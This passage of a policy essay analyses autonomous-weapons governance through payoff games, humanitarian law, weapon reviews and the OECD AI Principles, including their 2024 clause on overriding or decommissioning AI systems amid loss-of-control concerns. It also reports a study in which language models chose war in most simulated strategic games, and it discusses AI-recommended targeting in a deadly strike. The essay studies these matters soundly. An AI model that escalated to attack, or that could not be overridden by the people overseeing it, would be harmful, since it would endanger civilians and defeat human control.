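| Deploy | 4 | 1 |

A state that deploys gets 4 instead of 3 if the other state holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other state deploys too. Each state therefore does better by deploying whatever the other does, so both deploy and get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by deploying.

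Now suppose that deploying alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the weapon is unreliable or raises the risk of an accidental war. The other numbers stay the same. Let q be the probability that the other state holds back:

value of holding back = 3q

value of deploying = 2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + q

Holding back is better when 3q is greater than 1 + q, or when q is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Two states that trust each other will both hold back and have no reason to change course, but two that distrust each other will both deploy.

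The two games require different agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, states need enforcement. The penalty for deploying has to be greater than 1 to make holding back the better choice. If other states would detect only half of all violations, the penalty has to be greater than 2, so weaker detection requires a larger penalty. In the assurance game, states mainly need good reason to believe that their rivals are holding back. Inspections, shared test results or even a credible public commitment could be enough.

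Repeated interaction can replace some of the enforcement. Suppose each state holds back until the other deploys, and then deploys in every round after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round. Holding back is then the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least one third. This works only if each state can see what the other has done and can survive one round as the weaker side.

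In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four language models play a game in which each player chose between attacking and doing nothing, with outcomes ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. Any attack ended the game, so a victim could not retaliate later. War broke out in 65% of the 80 games with two players, almost always in the first round. Letting the players send public messages reduced the rate to 42.5%, even though the messages were not binding. Adding a third player raised the rate to 81.3%. Chupilkin cautions that models are not human decision-makers, so the results are weak evidence of how often governments would fight.

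It is hard to tell which game states are in. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These plans might mean American officials expect a large advantage from deploying alone. But a state in an assurance game would also deploy if it distrusted its rivals.

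Beliefs matter as much as the real payoffs. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who are unsure what AI weapons can do may overestimate the weapons' capabilities to avoid investing too little. In the game, they would then act as if deploying alone were worth 4 when it was really worth 2. Garcia adds that secrecy encourages worst-case assumptions about rivals, which lowers q. Payoffs can also differ between states. If one state gets 4 from deploying alone, it will deploy whatever its rival does, and a rival that would have preferred mutual restraint will then deploy too.

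### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a new treaty argue that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. A commander breaks that law by launching a weapon in a crowded city if it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. This argument is strong for individual strikes. Human Rights Watch found a violation at Minab under the existing duty to take precautions, without needing a rule about AI.

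Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can examine a particular weapon in its intended setting, which is not possible through a general treaty. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its policy requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

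Opponents also warn that early rules could block safer systems. A ban in 1980 on every weapon that fires without human approval would have prohibited the Phalanx gun, although no sailor could react fast enough to do its job. A treaty written around the failures of today's classifiers might forbid a later system that was better at sparing civilians, and treaties are slow to amend. This is a good reason to write rules about uses and effects instead of particular technologies, but a weaker reason to have no rules, because states can ban a narrow use. The CCW's 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently but still lets armies use lasers to measure distance.

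The argument from weapons reviews has bigger gaps. Some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons when the protocol was being drafted, but the idea did not win wide support, as the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* recounts. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons. It does not have to publish the result and usually has military reasons not to, so a rival cannot tell whether the review was careful or whether it took place.

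Few states are known to carry out reviews. More than 170 have joined the protocol, but the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of only nine countries: the United States, New Zealand and seven in Europe, including Germany and the United Kingdom. That count is old and was never complete, since it relied on governments' answers to a questionnaire, and secrecy makes any total uncertain. Only the United States appears both in the compendium and among the nine countries on Simmons-Edler and colleagues' list of military systems. Five countries on that list (the United States, Israel, Iran, Turkey and India) have not joined the protocol, so they have no treaty obligation under Article 36.

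AI also makes weapons harder to review well. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a system's performance can drift after deployment and that current certification procedures offer little guidance on how to measure this. A review completed before deployment may no longer be accurate after a few software updates.

A reviewer checks whether an army can use a weapon lawfully, and both of the systems on the disputed border could pass. But humanitarian law was not designed to stop a weapon from making war more likely, spreading to other countries or forcing a rival to respond, so even perfect reviews in every country would not address those risks.

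National reviews could still help if governments were more open about them. In an assurance game, a state that published its test methods and the limits it had set on its weapons would give its rivals reason to raise their estimate of q. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rivals would deploy whatever the state published.

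## What the OECD AI Principles say and how they work

States that want to reassure each other about AI need shared terms and expectations. The OECD's 2019 Recommendation was the first set that governments agreed on. They wrote it mainly with civilian life in mind, and its preamble mentions jobs, inequality, privacy and consumer protection, but not war.

### Drafting and adoption

The OECD began its work on AI in 2016 with a forum on where the technology was heading. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group to work out principles that might help people trust and adopt AI. According to the OECD, the group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee used the group's final paper to draft a Recommendation, approved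 the draft in mid-March, and sent it to the OECD Council, which adopted it at a meeting of ministers on 22 May 2019. Forty-two countries signed up at once (AIhub, *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019). They were the 36 OECD members of the time and six others.

The whole process took a year, whereas the experts in Geneva have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2017. The OECD probably moved faster because its members were mostly allies and the text would not force any of them to give anything up. The need for consensus in Geneva doesn't explain the difference on its own, because the OECD also normally decides by mutual agreement.

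### The ten principles

The first half of the Recommendation contains five values-based principles, most of them addressed to "AI actors". AI actors are the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life, from design to retirement, including those who only operate it.

| Principle | Main content |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | People should steer AI towards results that benefit people and the planet, such as less inequality. |
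| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | AI actors should respect these values and provide safeguards, such as a capacity for human oversight. |
| Transparency and explainability | AI actors should make people aware that they are dealing with AI, and give those it harms the information they need to challenge its output. |
| Robustness, security and safety | Systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, even under foreseeable misuse or in adverse conditions. |
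| Accountability | AI actors should answer for how their systems work, keep them traceable and manage their risks at every stage. |

The second half makes five recommendations. Governments should invest in AI research and help build the data, computing power and networks that AI needs. They should adapt regulations so that trustworthy systems can move from the laboratory into use, train people to work with AI, and support workers who lose their jobs to it. Lastly, they should cooperate internationally, for instance on technical standards. Much of this is about getting more AI into use, a very different aim from that of an arms treaty.

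The Principles almost always phrase their demands with "should", and they soften many of them with qualifications such as "appropriate to the context" and "where feasible and useful". This flexibility lets the same sentence apply to both a music recommender and a surgical robot, but it also makes it hard to show that anyone has failed to meet the Principles.

### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the Council replaced the 2019 definition of an AI system, which referred to human-defined objectives, with one under which objectives can also be implicit. The Council also added "content" to the list of outputs so that the definition would clearly cover generative AI, which produces outputs such as text and images.

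Under the definition, systems also differ in "their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD therefore treats autonomy as a matter of degree and sets no special rules above a certain level. The discussion in Geneva, by contrast, depends on a threshold, which a weapon crosses when it selects and attacks targets by itself.

The Council revised the principles themselves in May 2024. Two changes matter most for severe risks. Safeguards should now also address "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". In the same sentence, the Council also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" as its example of a safeguard.

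The other change is a new safety clause, which says there should be mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that a system can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way. According to the OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the idea came from discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023. The OECD's summary of the revisions mentions "human interaction" as the means of overriding a system, but the clause does not specify whether a person has to do it.

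### How a Recommendation takes effect

A Recommendation takes effect mainly through its Adherents. The AI Recommendation had 46 in December 2023: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counted it among ten adherents from outside the OECD, which would bring the total to 48.

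Adhering has some practical benefits. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group of governments and experts that merged its work with the OECD's in 2024, admits new members only if they adhere, according to the OECD's conditions for joining. New members also pay €20,000 a year. GPAI had 46 member countries in February 2026, by the OECD's count. Under the OECD's accession terms, a country that wants to join the OECD itself generally has to accept its existing legal instruments, including the AI Recommendation.

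The Principles have had their clearest effect on definitions. In 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, was drafting a convention on AI. Both adopted the OECD's new definition of an AI system. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, describes the convention as the first international treaty of its kind. The AI Act is binding law and the convention binds the states that join it, so the OECD's non-binding definition now helps determine who must obey European law, although both instruments largely leave out defence.

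The Principles' influence on national policy is harder to trace. The OECD reports that Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Turkey based their national AI strategies partly on the Principles, and that Israel and the United Kingdom wrote cross-sector principles that reflect them. The British and Israeli principles, like the OECD's, are not binding, so a government can adopt the OECD's language without creating any legal duty.

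Finally, the Council instructed the digital policy committee to report on implementation within five years of adoption, which led to the 2024 review. The next report is due by May 2029, five years after the 2024 revision, and later ones at least every ten years. That may be often enough for a statement of values, but not for AI-guided weapons, whose software can be updated several times a month. The committee is made up of officials from the governments under review, so it is unlikely to judge them harshly.

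### What the reviews have measured

The 2024 review found that 41 of the 46 Adherents had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. The OECD's policy database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. National officials supply the entries through a twice-yearly OECD survey. The review concluded that the evidence indicated progress on each of the ten principles.

The number of initiatives in the database is good evidence that governments have been active on AI, but much weaker evidence that AI has become safer, because a research grant or a scholarship scheme counts as an initiative just as a law does. It also doesn't establish that the Principles caused the activity. Adherents and the European Union reported 850 of the initiatives, and the other 170 came from places that had not signed up to the Principles. Yet the OECD's web page *AI principles* describes more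 than 1,000 initiatives in the database as following the Principles.

Comparing Adherents with other countries gives only weak evidence of the Principles' influence, because most Adherents are rich, and rich countries would probably have written more AI strategies anyway. About 89% of Adherents had a strategy in early 2024. EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that a separate global index found a national AI policy or equivalent in only 54% of 135 countries. The same index found that 164 of 215 recent AI frameworks were non-binding, so where the Principles do shape national policy, they may often lead to more soft law.

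Some governments told the OECD that they lacked technical knowledge and money, and that the Principles were too general to turn into practical measures. Several thought the Principles would not be enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation. These answers came from a small group, though, and the review's chart of the main risks draws on only seven respondents, who mostly chose from a ready-made list.

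The review's examples for the principle on robustness, security and safety were impact assessments for public bodies, better records of data, and laws on self-driving cars, none of which concerned weapons.

The OECD has since tried to measure implementation more systematically. *The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026) combines 28 indicators into scores for the OECD's member countries. Each component has a score from 0 to 1, according to a speech by Philip Lane, the European Central Bank's chief economist, that the OECD quotes. The results for 2023 and 2024 differed widely between countries and between components, according to *ОЕСР* (NRAT, 2026), a summary from Ukraine's national repository of academic texts. Lane used the index in his speech, given in March 2026, to discuss AI and the euro area's economy.

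The index is less useful for judging safety because its five components match the five recommendations to governments, such as investment and skills, rather than the five principles, which cover human oversight, safety and accountability. A country could score well even if its companies or army ignored those principles. The OECD cautions that the index is not a ranking or an absolute measure of implementation. The index also leaves out Adherents that are not OECD members, although the OECD plans to add them as data become available.

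Adherents had also asked for more practical help. In February 2026 the OECD published guidance on how companies should check for and deal with harm from AI. It later released an online toolkit that helps officials find other countries' policies to adapt, as Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes. This help may make the Principles easier to apply, but it doesn't change their legal status.

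### The G20 version

China and Russia were not among the Adherents in the OECD's 2023 list, but they endorsed very similar principles as members of the G20, a forum of large economies. In June 2019, a few weeks after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, the G20's digital and trade ministers agreed on a set of AI principles based on it, and the G20 leaders welcomed these at their summit in Osaka. The G20 AI Principles keep the OECD's structure of five principles and five recommendations, and most of its language.

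This was a diplomatic achievement because the United States, China and Russia have all endorsed a text under which AI should be robust, safe and accountable. Diplomats can quote it to any of the three without having to answer the objection that it is a Western invention.

But the G20 endorsement commits China and Russia to very little. The G20 principles are explicitly non-binding, and supporting them does not make a country an Adherent to the OECD Recommendation. Saudi Arabia, for example, was in the G20 in 2019 but joined the Recommendation only six years later. China and Russia have not committed to the OECD to carry out the Recommendation, and the OECD does not assess in its reports to its Council whether they do. The G20 also endorsed the 2019 wording, which lacks the later additions on misuse and on overriding a dangerous system. The G20 text, like the OECD's, has no rule about weapons,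 so the endorsement is not an agreement on how armies may use AI.

### Applying the principles to an autonomous weapon

Suppose a company builds a small drone that carries a warhead and can circle over ten square kilometres for an hour. A vision model trained on pictures of armoured vehicles searches the ground below, and the drone dives at the first vehicle that matches. Nobody has to approve the attack, but an operator can watch the video and call it off as long as the radio link works. The drone is an autonomous weapon and, because it relies on a trained model, it also fits the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD does not deal with arms, but the Recommendation is not limited to particular sectors, according to *AI Watch* by the law firm White & Case, so we can ask what its wording would require of this drone.

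**Robustness and safety.** The company should make sure that the drone works in adverse conditions, which on a battlefield would include snow, smoke, camouflage, decoys and jamming. It should also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a unit launching the drone over a town full of lorries and buses. These demands are sensible because classifiers can perform badly outside the conditions they were trained for.

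The Recommendation says the drone should not pose "unreasonable" risks, but that standard is hard to apply. One army might accept one wrong vehicle in a hundred and another might accept one in ten, and the Recommendation gives no basis for choosing between them. Unlike most products, this drone kills people when it works perfectly, so its users need a separate rule about whom it may kill.

The 2024 clause on overriding a system is also hard to apply to the drone, because the operator's abort button depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. The company could program the drone to abandon its attack when it loses the link, but then the enemy could stop the attack by jamming, and resistance to jamming is a major reason for building such drones. An army could argue that an override is not "appropriate" here. It could also fit a timer that disables the drone after an hour and argue that this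 satisfies the clause, which does not require a person to intervene. But the timer would not stop the drone from attacking a bus that it mistook for a troop carrier after ten minutes.

The Recommendation's safeguard is a "capacity" for human agency and oversight, which it gives only as an example of what AI actors might provide. An operator who can watch and abort an attack probably satisfies it. An operator with forty drones on one screen and a few seconds to react to each might also satisfy it, because the Recommendation sets no minimum time, no limit on the number of weapons per person and no requirement to approve each attack. The wording on misuse is more helpful because it would favour a lock that stops the drone from attacking outside the area its commander has set.

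The Principles would add most on accountability. Under them, the company and the army should be able to trace the training data, processes and decisions behind an attack, so that they can analyse what happened and answer questions about it. The drone would need to transmit or store its images, its software version, the match that triggered the dive and the identity of whoever launched it. Such records would have helped after the airstrikes in which the American military could not say whether AI was involved. The Principles also cover risk management at every phase of a system's life. An army that followed them would test the drone again after a software update, which a single legal review before deployment does not ensure.

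But the Recommendation does not specify who is entitled to ask the questions, so an army could keep perfect logs and classify all of them. The Recommendation also does not settle how to divide the blame among the programmer, the supplier of the training data and the commander, since each is accountable according to their role and the context. The transparency principle fits even less well. It gives people whom an AI system has harmed a way to challenge its output, which makes sense for someone refused a loan, but a person killed by the drone cannot use it.

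The Principles require respect for the rule of law, which can reasonably be read to include humanitarian law. This reading adds no duties beyond those an army already has, and it doesn't settle what those duties mean for a weapon that chooses its own targets. The Recommendation does not mention distinction or proportionality, and it has no standard of its own for lawful killing.

An attack can therefore follow the Principles and still break the law of war, or the reverse. A well-tested drone with an attentive operator and complete records could destroy a single troop carrier beside a crowded market, killing so many civilians that the attack was disproportionate and illegal. A drone with no logs could lawfully destroy a tank in an empty desert.

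The Recommendation also does not ban any weapons. It does not sort AI systems by risk, as White & Case point out, so it has no category for systems too dangerous to use. The EU's AI Act has such a category for civilian AI, which shows that governments can write prohibitions when they want to.

The OECD has no right to examine a weapon, its software or its test results. It learns about national policies mostly from what governments choose to report. If two rival states both promised to follow the Principles, each would still have to guess how the other's drones behaved.

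## The OECD's expert dialogue and tools on severe AI risks

Since 2023, the OECD has asked experts which AI risks governments should prepare for and has collected evidence of harm. It cannot inspect weapons, and most of this work concerns civilian AI. Autonomous weapons come up only occasionally, mainly in texts that the OECD does not present as its own view.

### The Expert Group on AI Futures

In March 2023, as part of an initiative on existential risks, the OECD held a closed workshop where its staff could question leading AI technologists about emerging risks (OECD, 2023). A standing group, the Expert Group on AI Futures, followed in July. It informally advises the OECD's working party of national AI officials and had more than 65 members by June 2024.

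The group's first co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Russell had helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about small drones that hunt people, to promote a ban on autonomous weapons.

The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) describes the group's plan to list possible risks, benefits and policies, choose the most important, write scenarios about them and look for gaps in what governments were doing. The OECD holds the meetings under the Chatham House Rule, so participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Company employees can therefore speak more freely, but readers of the minutes can't tell whether a warning against regulation came from an academic or from someone whose employer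 would have to comply.

### How the group chose its priorities

OECD staff drew on research, earlier events and ideas from the group's members to list 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. From August 2023 they asked members to score each of these 131 items from 0 to 10 on two scales, which the OECD explains in its summary of the group's second meeting.

The first scale, importance, measured how much governments should focus on an item given the size and probability of its effects. The second, actionability, measured how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, preferably within the next 10 to 20 years, if they had the political will. A risk scored 10 for actionability if those countries could almost certainly remove nearly all of it by themselves. Staff also measured how much members disagreed, since an average of 5 could come from a split between scores of 0 and 10.

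The actionability scale gives higher scores to problems that allies can solve among themselves. OECD members could agree, without China or Russia, on who pays when a chatbot causes harm. Limits on autonomous weapons would probably score lower, because an agreement among allies would not limit their rivals' weapons.

Staff sketched desirable and undesirable futures using items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. This filter could exclude a grave risk because friendly governments could do little about it. International competition passed the filter, as the cause of a "race to the bottom" on AI safety and ethics. Members asked staff to make clear that a low actionability score meant an item was difficult to act on, not that it was a low priority. Some members also worried that people give higher scores to risks they already understand.

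By June 2024, according to the OECD, the list had shrunk to 125 items, including 38 risks and 66 policy options. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), published that November, narrowed the list to ten risks, ten benefits and ten policy priorities.

*AI's potential futures*, the OECD's summary of the report, lists the ten risks: cyberattacks, disinformation, competitive races, AI with the wrong objectives, concentrated power, failures in critical systems, surveillance, governments that cannot keep up, opaque systems and inequality. None is specifically about weapons or war, and the summary does not mention either.

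The risk closest to autonomous weapons is that of competitive races, in which companies and countries put speed before safety and deploy systems without enough testing. The proposed remedy is for governments to agree on global safety standards. The same reasoning applies to armies, but the summary describes the resulting harm as societal and economic.

Another of the ten priorities is to ban "red line" uses of AI, such as those that can severely infringe human rights or are prone to misuse. A weapon that attacks people without human approval might well fit that description, but the summary does not make that connection. The key findings of *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter in the OECD's digital economy outlook, have a similar emphasis. Their examples of critical risks are disinformation and threats to human rights. Russell co-chaired the group, so it can hardly have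 been unaware of autonomous weapons. The OECD's civilian remit is a likelier explanation for the omission.

### Nuclear comparisons and forecasts

In September 2023 the group's members disagreed about whether nuclear treaties are a good model for AI. One argued that the comparison quickly fails because AI is embedded in society and its harms are invisible. Others replied that radiation is invisible too. The dispute about visibility matters less for autonomous weapons because the victims of a drone strike are visible, although outsiders usually cannot see what part software played in the strike.

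The group then began a paper on how far lessons from governing other technologies, such as nuclear energy and biological weapons, apply to AI. A draft was under way in June 2024, but the OECD does not appear to have published it. Outside the OECD, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history. It acknowledges that critics often object that the two fields differ, but argues that such comparisons can still inform policy. For autonomous weapons, that argument seems more plausible for procedures such as crisis hotlines than for controls on materials, since anyone can buy most of the parts of a small drone.

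The OECD also does not seem to have published any results from the group's forecasting exercise, for which it planned to send invitations in July 2024. It worked with Hypermind, a forecasting company, on a plan to have experts estimate the probability of the benefits and risks that the group had identified, and to compare their answers with those of "superforecasters", people with a good record of prediction who need not know much about AI. Separate estimates of probability would have been a useful check on the group's priorities, because the survey had combined probability and impact into a single score.

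The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes four scenarios for AI, from stalled to accelerated progress, and contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

### Risk thresholds

A threshold is a point set in advance beyond which a developer has to take extra precautions. In 2024 the OECD surveyed experts and opened a public consultation on thresholds for advanced AI. The OECD's *Seeking your views* asked, among other things, whether limits based on computing power were appropriate and what should happen to systems that exceed a threshold.

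*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part and gave their views on up to 98 statements. The survey distinguished four main kinds of threshold. It did not cover weapons, so the last column of this table applies each kind to an attack drone with a small vision model.

| Threshold | What it is based on | Applied to the drone |
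|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computing power used to train the model | The model would probably fall far below any limit meant for advanced AI. |
| Capability | What the model can do, together with adequate safeguards | Recognising vehicles has many harmless uses, so the ability alone reveals little. |
| Red line | Capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | A ban on recognising people would also catch the software in self-driving cars. |
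| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | This fits best, but it needs reliable estimates of wrongful deaths. |

Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold and that governments should be able to enforce the threshold. They did not want companies or governments to set thresholds alone. They disagreed about computing power, which is easy to measure but also easy to game, though most agreed that it alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. They also saw a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk. This would be a serious problem for a weapon whose test results are secret.

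A risk threshold also has to specify what it counts. Suppose an army allows a drone flight if the chance of it killing a group of civilians is no more than 1 in 1,000. The number is invented. If every flight carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one such attack in 2,000 flights is:

1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%

Every flight would meet the threshold, but civilians would still very probably die. An army that cared about total civilian deaths would need a second limit for the whole campaign.

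The survey's broad agreement may overstate support for thresholds, because participants were never explicitly asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some participants questioned their suitability. The project has produced evidence about expert opinion but no agreed OECD threshold. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the British government's AI Security Institute and the OECD continued the discussion in an expert session at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025.

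### Incidents, hazards and disasters

Thresholds are meant to prevent harm. In 2024, the OECD also published a set of terms for classifying harm that AI has caused or might cause.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident. |
| AI incident | It has led, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, a violation of human rights or damage to property. |
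| Serious AI incident | The harm is graver, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights. |
| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may strain or exceed its ability to cope. |

The strike on the school in Minab is hard to classify under these definitions. If an AI system helped to turn the school into an approved target, the strike was a serious AI incident. The definition covers use and indirect harm, so it would apply even if the system worked correctly and the only error was in an old database. If planners took the coordinates from a list without any help from AI, the strike was not an AI incident. The press has reported that Maven recommended the site, which favours the first possibility but does not settle the question. The strike would be an AI disaster only if it also strained the community's ability to cope.

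The definitions work less well for weapons that function as intended. Under a literal reading, an autonomous weapon that lawfully killed an enemy soldier would cause a serious AI incident, because a person died. The OECD's terms cover harm whether or not the law of war permitted it, so a count of serious incidents would mix lawful attacks with possible war crimes.

The OECD's incident monitor finds its cases in news reports and uses AI to sort and summarise them. Its entry on Minab presents Maven's contribution as established, although the classification depends on that point. The monitor also records warnings. The OECD's *UN and Red Cross Urge Global Regulation of Autonomous AI Weapons* (2026) covers an appeal for binding rules, and according to its AI-generated explanation, no actual harm has been confirmed. The number of entries is a poor measure of harm, because an appeal by diplomats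 and a strike that kills a hundred people can each become one entry.

Collecting cases from the press also leaves out many of them, because near misses seldom become public. The mistake over the exam list was a hazard that outsiders know about only because the Israeli officer who caught it spoke to journalists. Armies may also keep AI's role secret or fail to record it.

News coverage of AI incidents is also uneven. If two armies each caused 100 incidents, and reporters learned of 50 of the first army's and 5 of the second's, the first army would appear to have caused ten times as many. Confidential reporting, which airlines use for near misses, could fill some of these gaps, but the OECD cannot require an army to take part.

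### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD gets some information directly from AI developers. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD runs a questionnaire in which developers describe how they apply the code, and it publishes their answers. Twenty organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round in 2025.

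The original questionnaire has seven parts, which cover how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it discloses, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it does, and how its work benefits society. A second version is also voluntary, according to *Projects*, a web page by Eunseo Choi, who has worked on the framework at the OECD.

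None of the seven original parts is about military use. Weapons appear mainly as a form of misuse, because the code asks developers to consider whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A company could therefore answer in detail without disclosing which armed forces use its models or what for. The framework is also a poor fit for makers of narrow targeting software, since the G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced general models.

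### Red lines on the OECD's website

The OECD came close to doing its own work on prohibitions. At the expert group's meeting in November 2024, the head of a GPAI support centre in Tokyo presented a possible project for 2025 to identify technically achievable and politically feasible red lines in high-risk industries. According to the OECD, one expert called the idea timely but warned that bans could also block useful applications. The group settled on scenarios as its main task instead.

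The plainest reference to a ban on autonomous weapons is in a 2025 article by outside authors, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, in the "Civil society" section of the OECD's AI website. The article defines red lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions and divides them into unacceptable uses by people and unacceptable behaviours by AI systems. Its list of unacceptable uses includes lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring and running critical infrastructure without human oversight.

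A disclaimer at the end says the opinions are solely the authors' and do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD, GPAI or their member countries. The article is therefore not evidence that the OECD wants to prohibit these weapons. It also mentions them only as an example, without defining them or arguing for a ban.

The paper is more useful as a guide to writing a prohibition. It recommends starting with clear examples of what to prohibit and what to allow, then narrowing the grey area between them. For autonomous weapons, a drone that searches a city for people to kill could be a clear example of what to prohibit, and a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles a clear example of what to allow. A drone that attacks only tanks in an empty desert would be in the grey area, and diplomats would have to decide whether to prohibit it.

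The paper also calls for developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a red line, much as nuclear plant operators have to prove that their plants are safe. It acknowledges that developers of current language models probably cannot do this. Applying the requirement to weapons would be harder still, because the state that would judge the proof is often also the customer.

The article supports the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed it, urging governments to reach a political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

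### The Athens Roundtable

The Future Society, a non-profit that helped found the campaign, took the idea to the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law that met in London on 4 December 2025. A closed session on red lines brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including people from the OECD, UNESCO and leading AI companies. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes seven areas they discussed, one of which was autonomous weapons and military escalation.

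Participants proposed that no AI system should select or attack people without meaningful human control, and that a person should explicitly confirm every lethal engagement. They also proposed prohibiting systems that cannot tell combatants from civilians or cannot assess proportionality, and any system able to launch nuclear weapons by itself. These ideas had notable support but not full consensus. Because the organisers were campaigning for red lines and had selected the participants, this support is weak evidence of what governments would accept.

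Some of the proposals would also change much less than others. A rule that a person must confirm each attack would not have stopped the strike on Minab if, as Petraeus believes, a person made the final decision. It would also have allowed the 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described in Gaza. Participants acknowledged how hard it is to verify whether a human is merely "rubber-stamping" a machine's choice.

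The proportionality test, by contrast, might prohibit almost every autonomous weapon, since no existing system is known to be able to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. It also conflicts with the ICRC's position that people should make this judgement, which implies that even a machine that could pass the test shouldn't make it.

Participants disagreed about where to pursue such rules. Several wanted to use the existing UN talks and present the red lines as interpretations of humanitarian law. Others feared that non-democratic states would stall or dilute the rules there. For chemical, biological and nuclear threats, some suggested asking courts to extend existing treaties to AI, but autonomous weapons have no dedicated treaty to extend. Participants broadly preferred gradual steps to waiting for an ambitious treaty. Examples included conditions in government purchasing and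 model laws that countries could adapt. They saw the OECD's role as developing shared terms and comparable approaches to enforcement.

The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. By early December 2026 governments had not reached a general agreement on red lines. The G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December was the only main 2026 meeting still to come at which participants had hoped for progress. The prospects for a treaty on autonomous weapons were no better, after governments failed in November to open negotiations under the CCW.

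## Why civilian AI bodies leave out defence, and what still reaches the military

Civilian AI bodies normally don't mention weapons, and the OECD follows this practice in its Recommendation. The EU, the Council of Europe and the UN have gone further and explicitly excluded defence from their main civilian AI texts. Some civilian ideas still reach armed forces, mostly because defence ministries write similar principles and buy from companies that also have civilian customers.

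### GPAI's exclusion and the 2024 merger

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which its members approved in Tokyo, contains the most explicit exclusion: "GPAI will not work on issues of national defence." In the same paragraph, the members agreed that GPAI should focus on applying AI principles rather than developing high-level norms, so it probably would not have drafted rules for weapons even without that exclusion.

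It is unclear whether the clause survived GPAI's merger with the OECD's AI work. GPAI (2024) did not repeat or repeal the clause in its concept note for the merger. The note cites the existing terms of reference for their annex of AI principles and places the new partnership under the OECD's rules of procedure. GPAI (2024) listed malicious uses among AI's risks and promised to promote peace in the July 2024 declaration announcing the merger, but did not mention defence. A lawyer could argue that the 2022 terms lapsed with the old structure, or that they still apply wherever the members did not change them.

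The change in voting rules probably matters more. In the old GPAI, a two-thirds majority could usually overrule a member that objected. The merged partnership decides by consensus, so any of its 46 member countries could keep a defence project off the work programme. There is also little sign of demand for such a project. According to GPAI (2026), ministers meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 discussed priorities that included data on computing power, AI agents and AI in agriculture, but nothing military.

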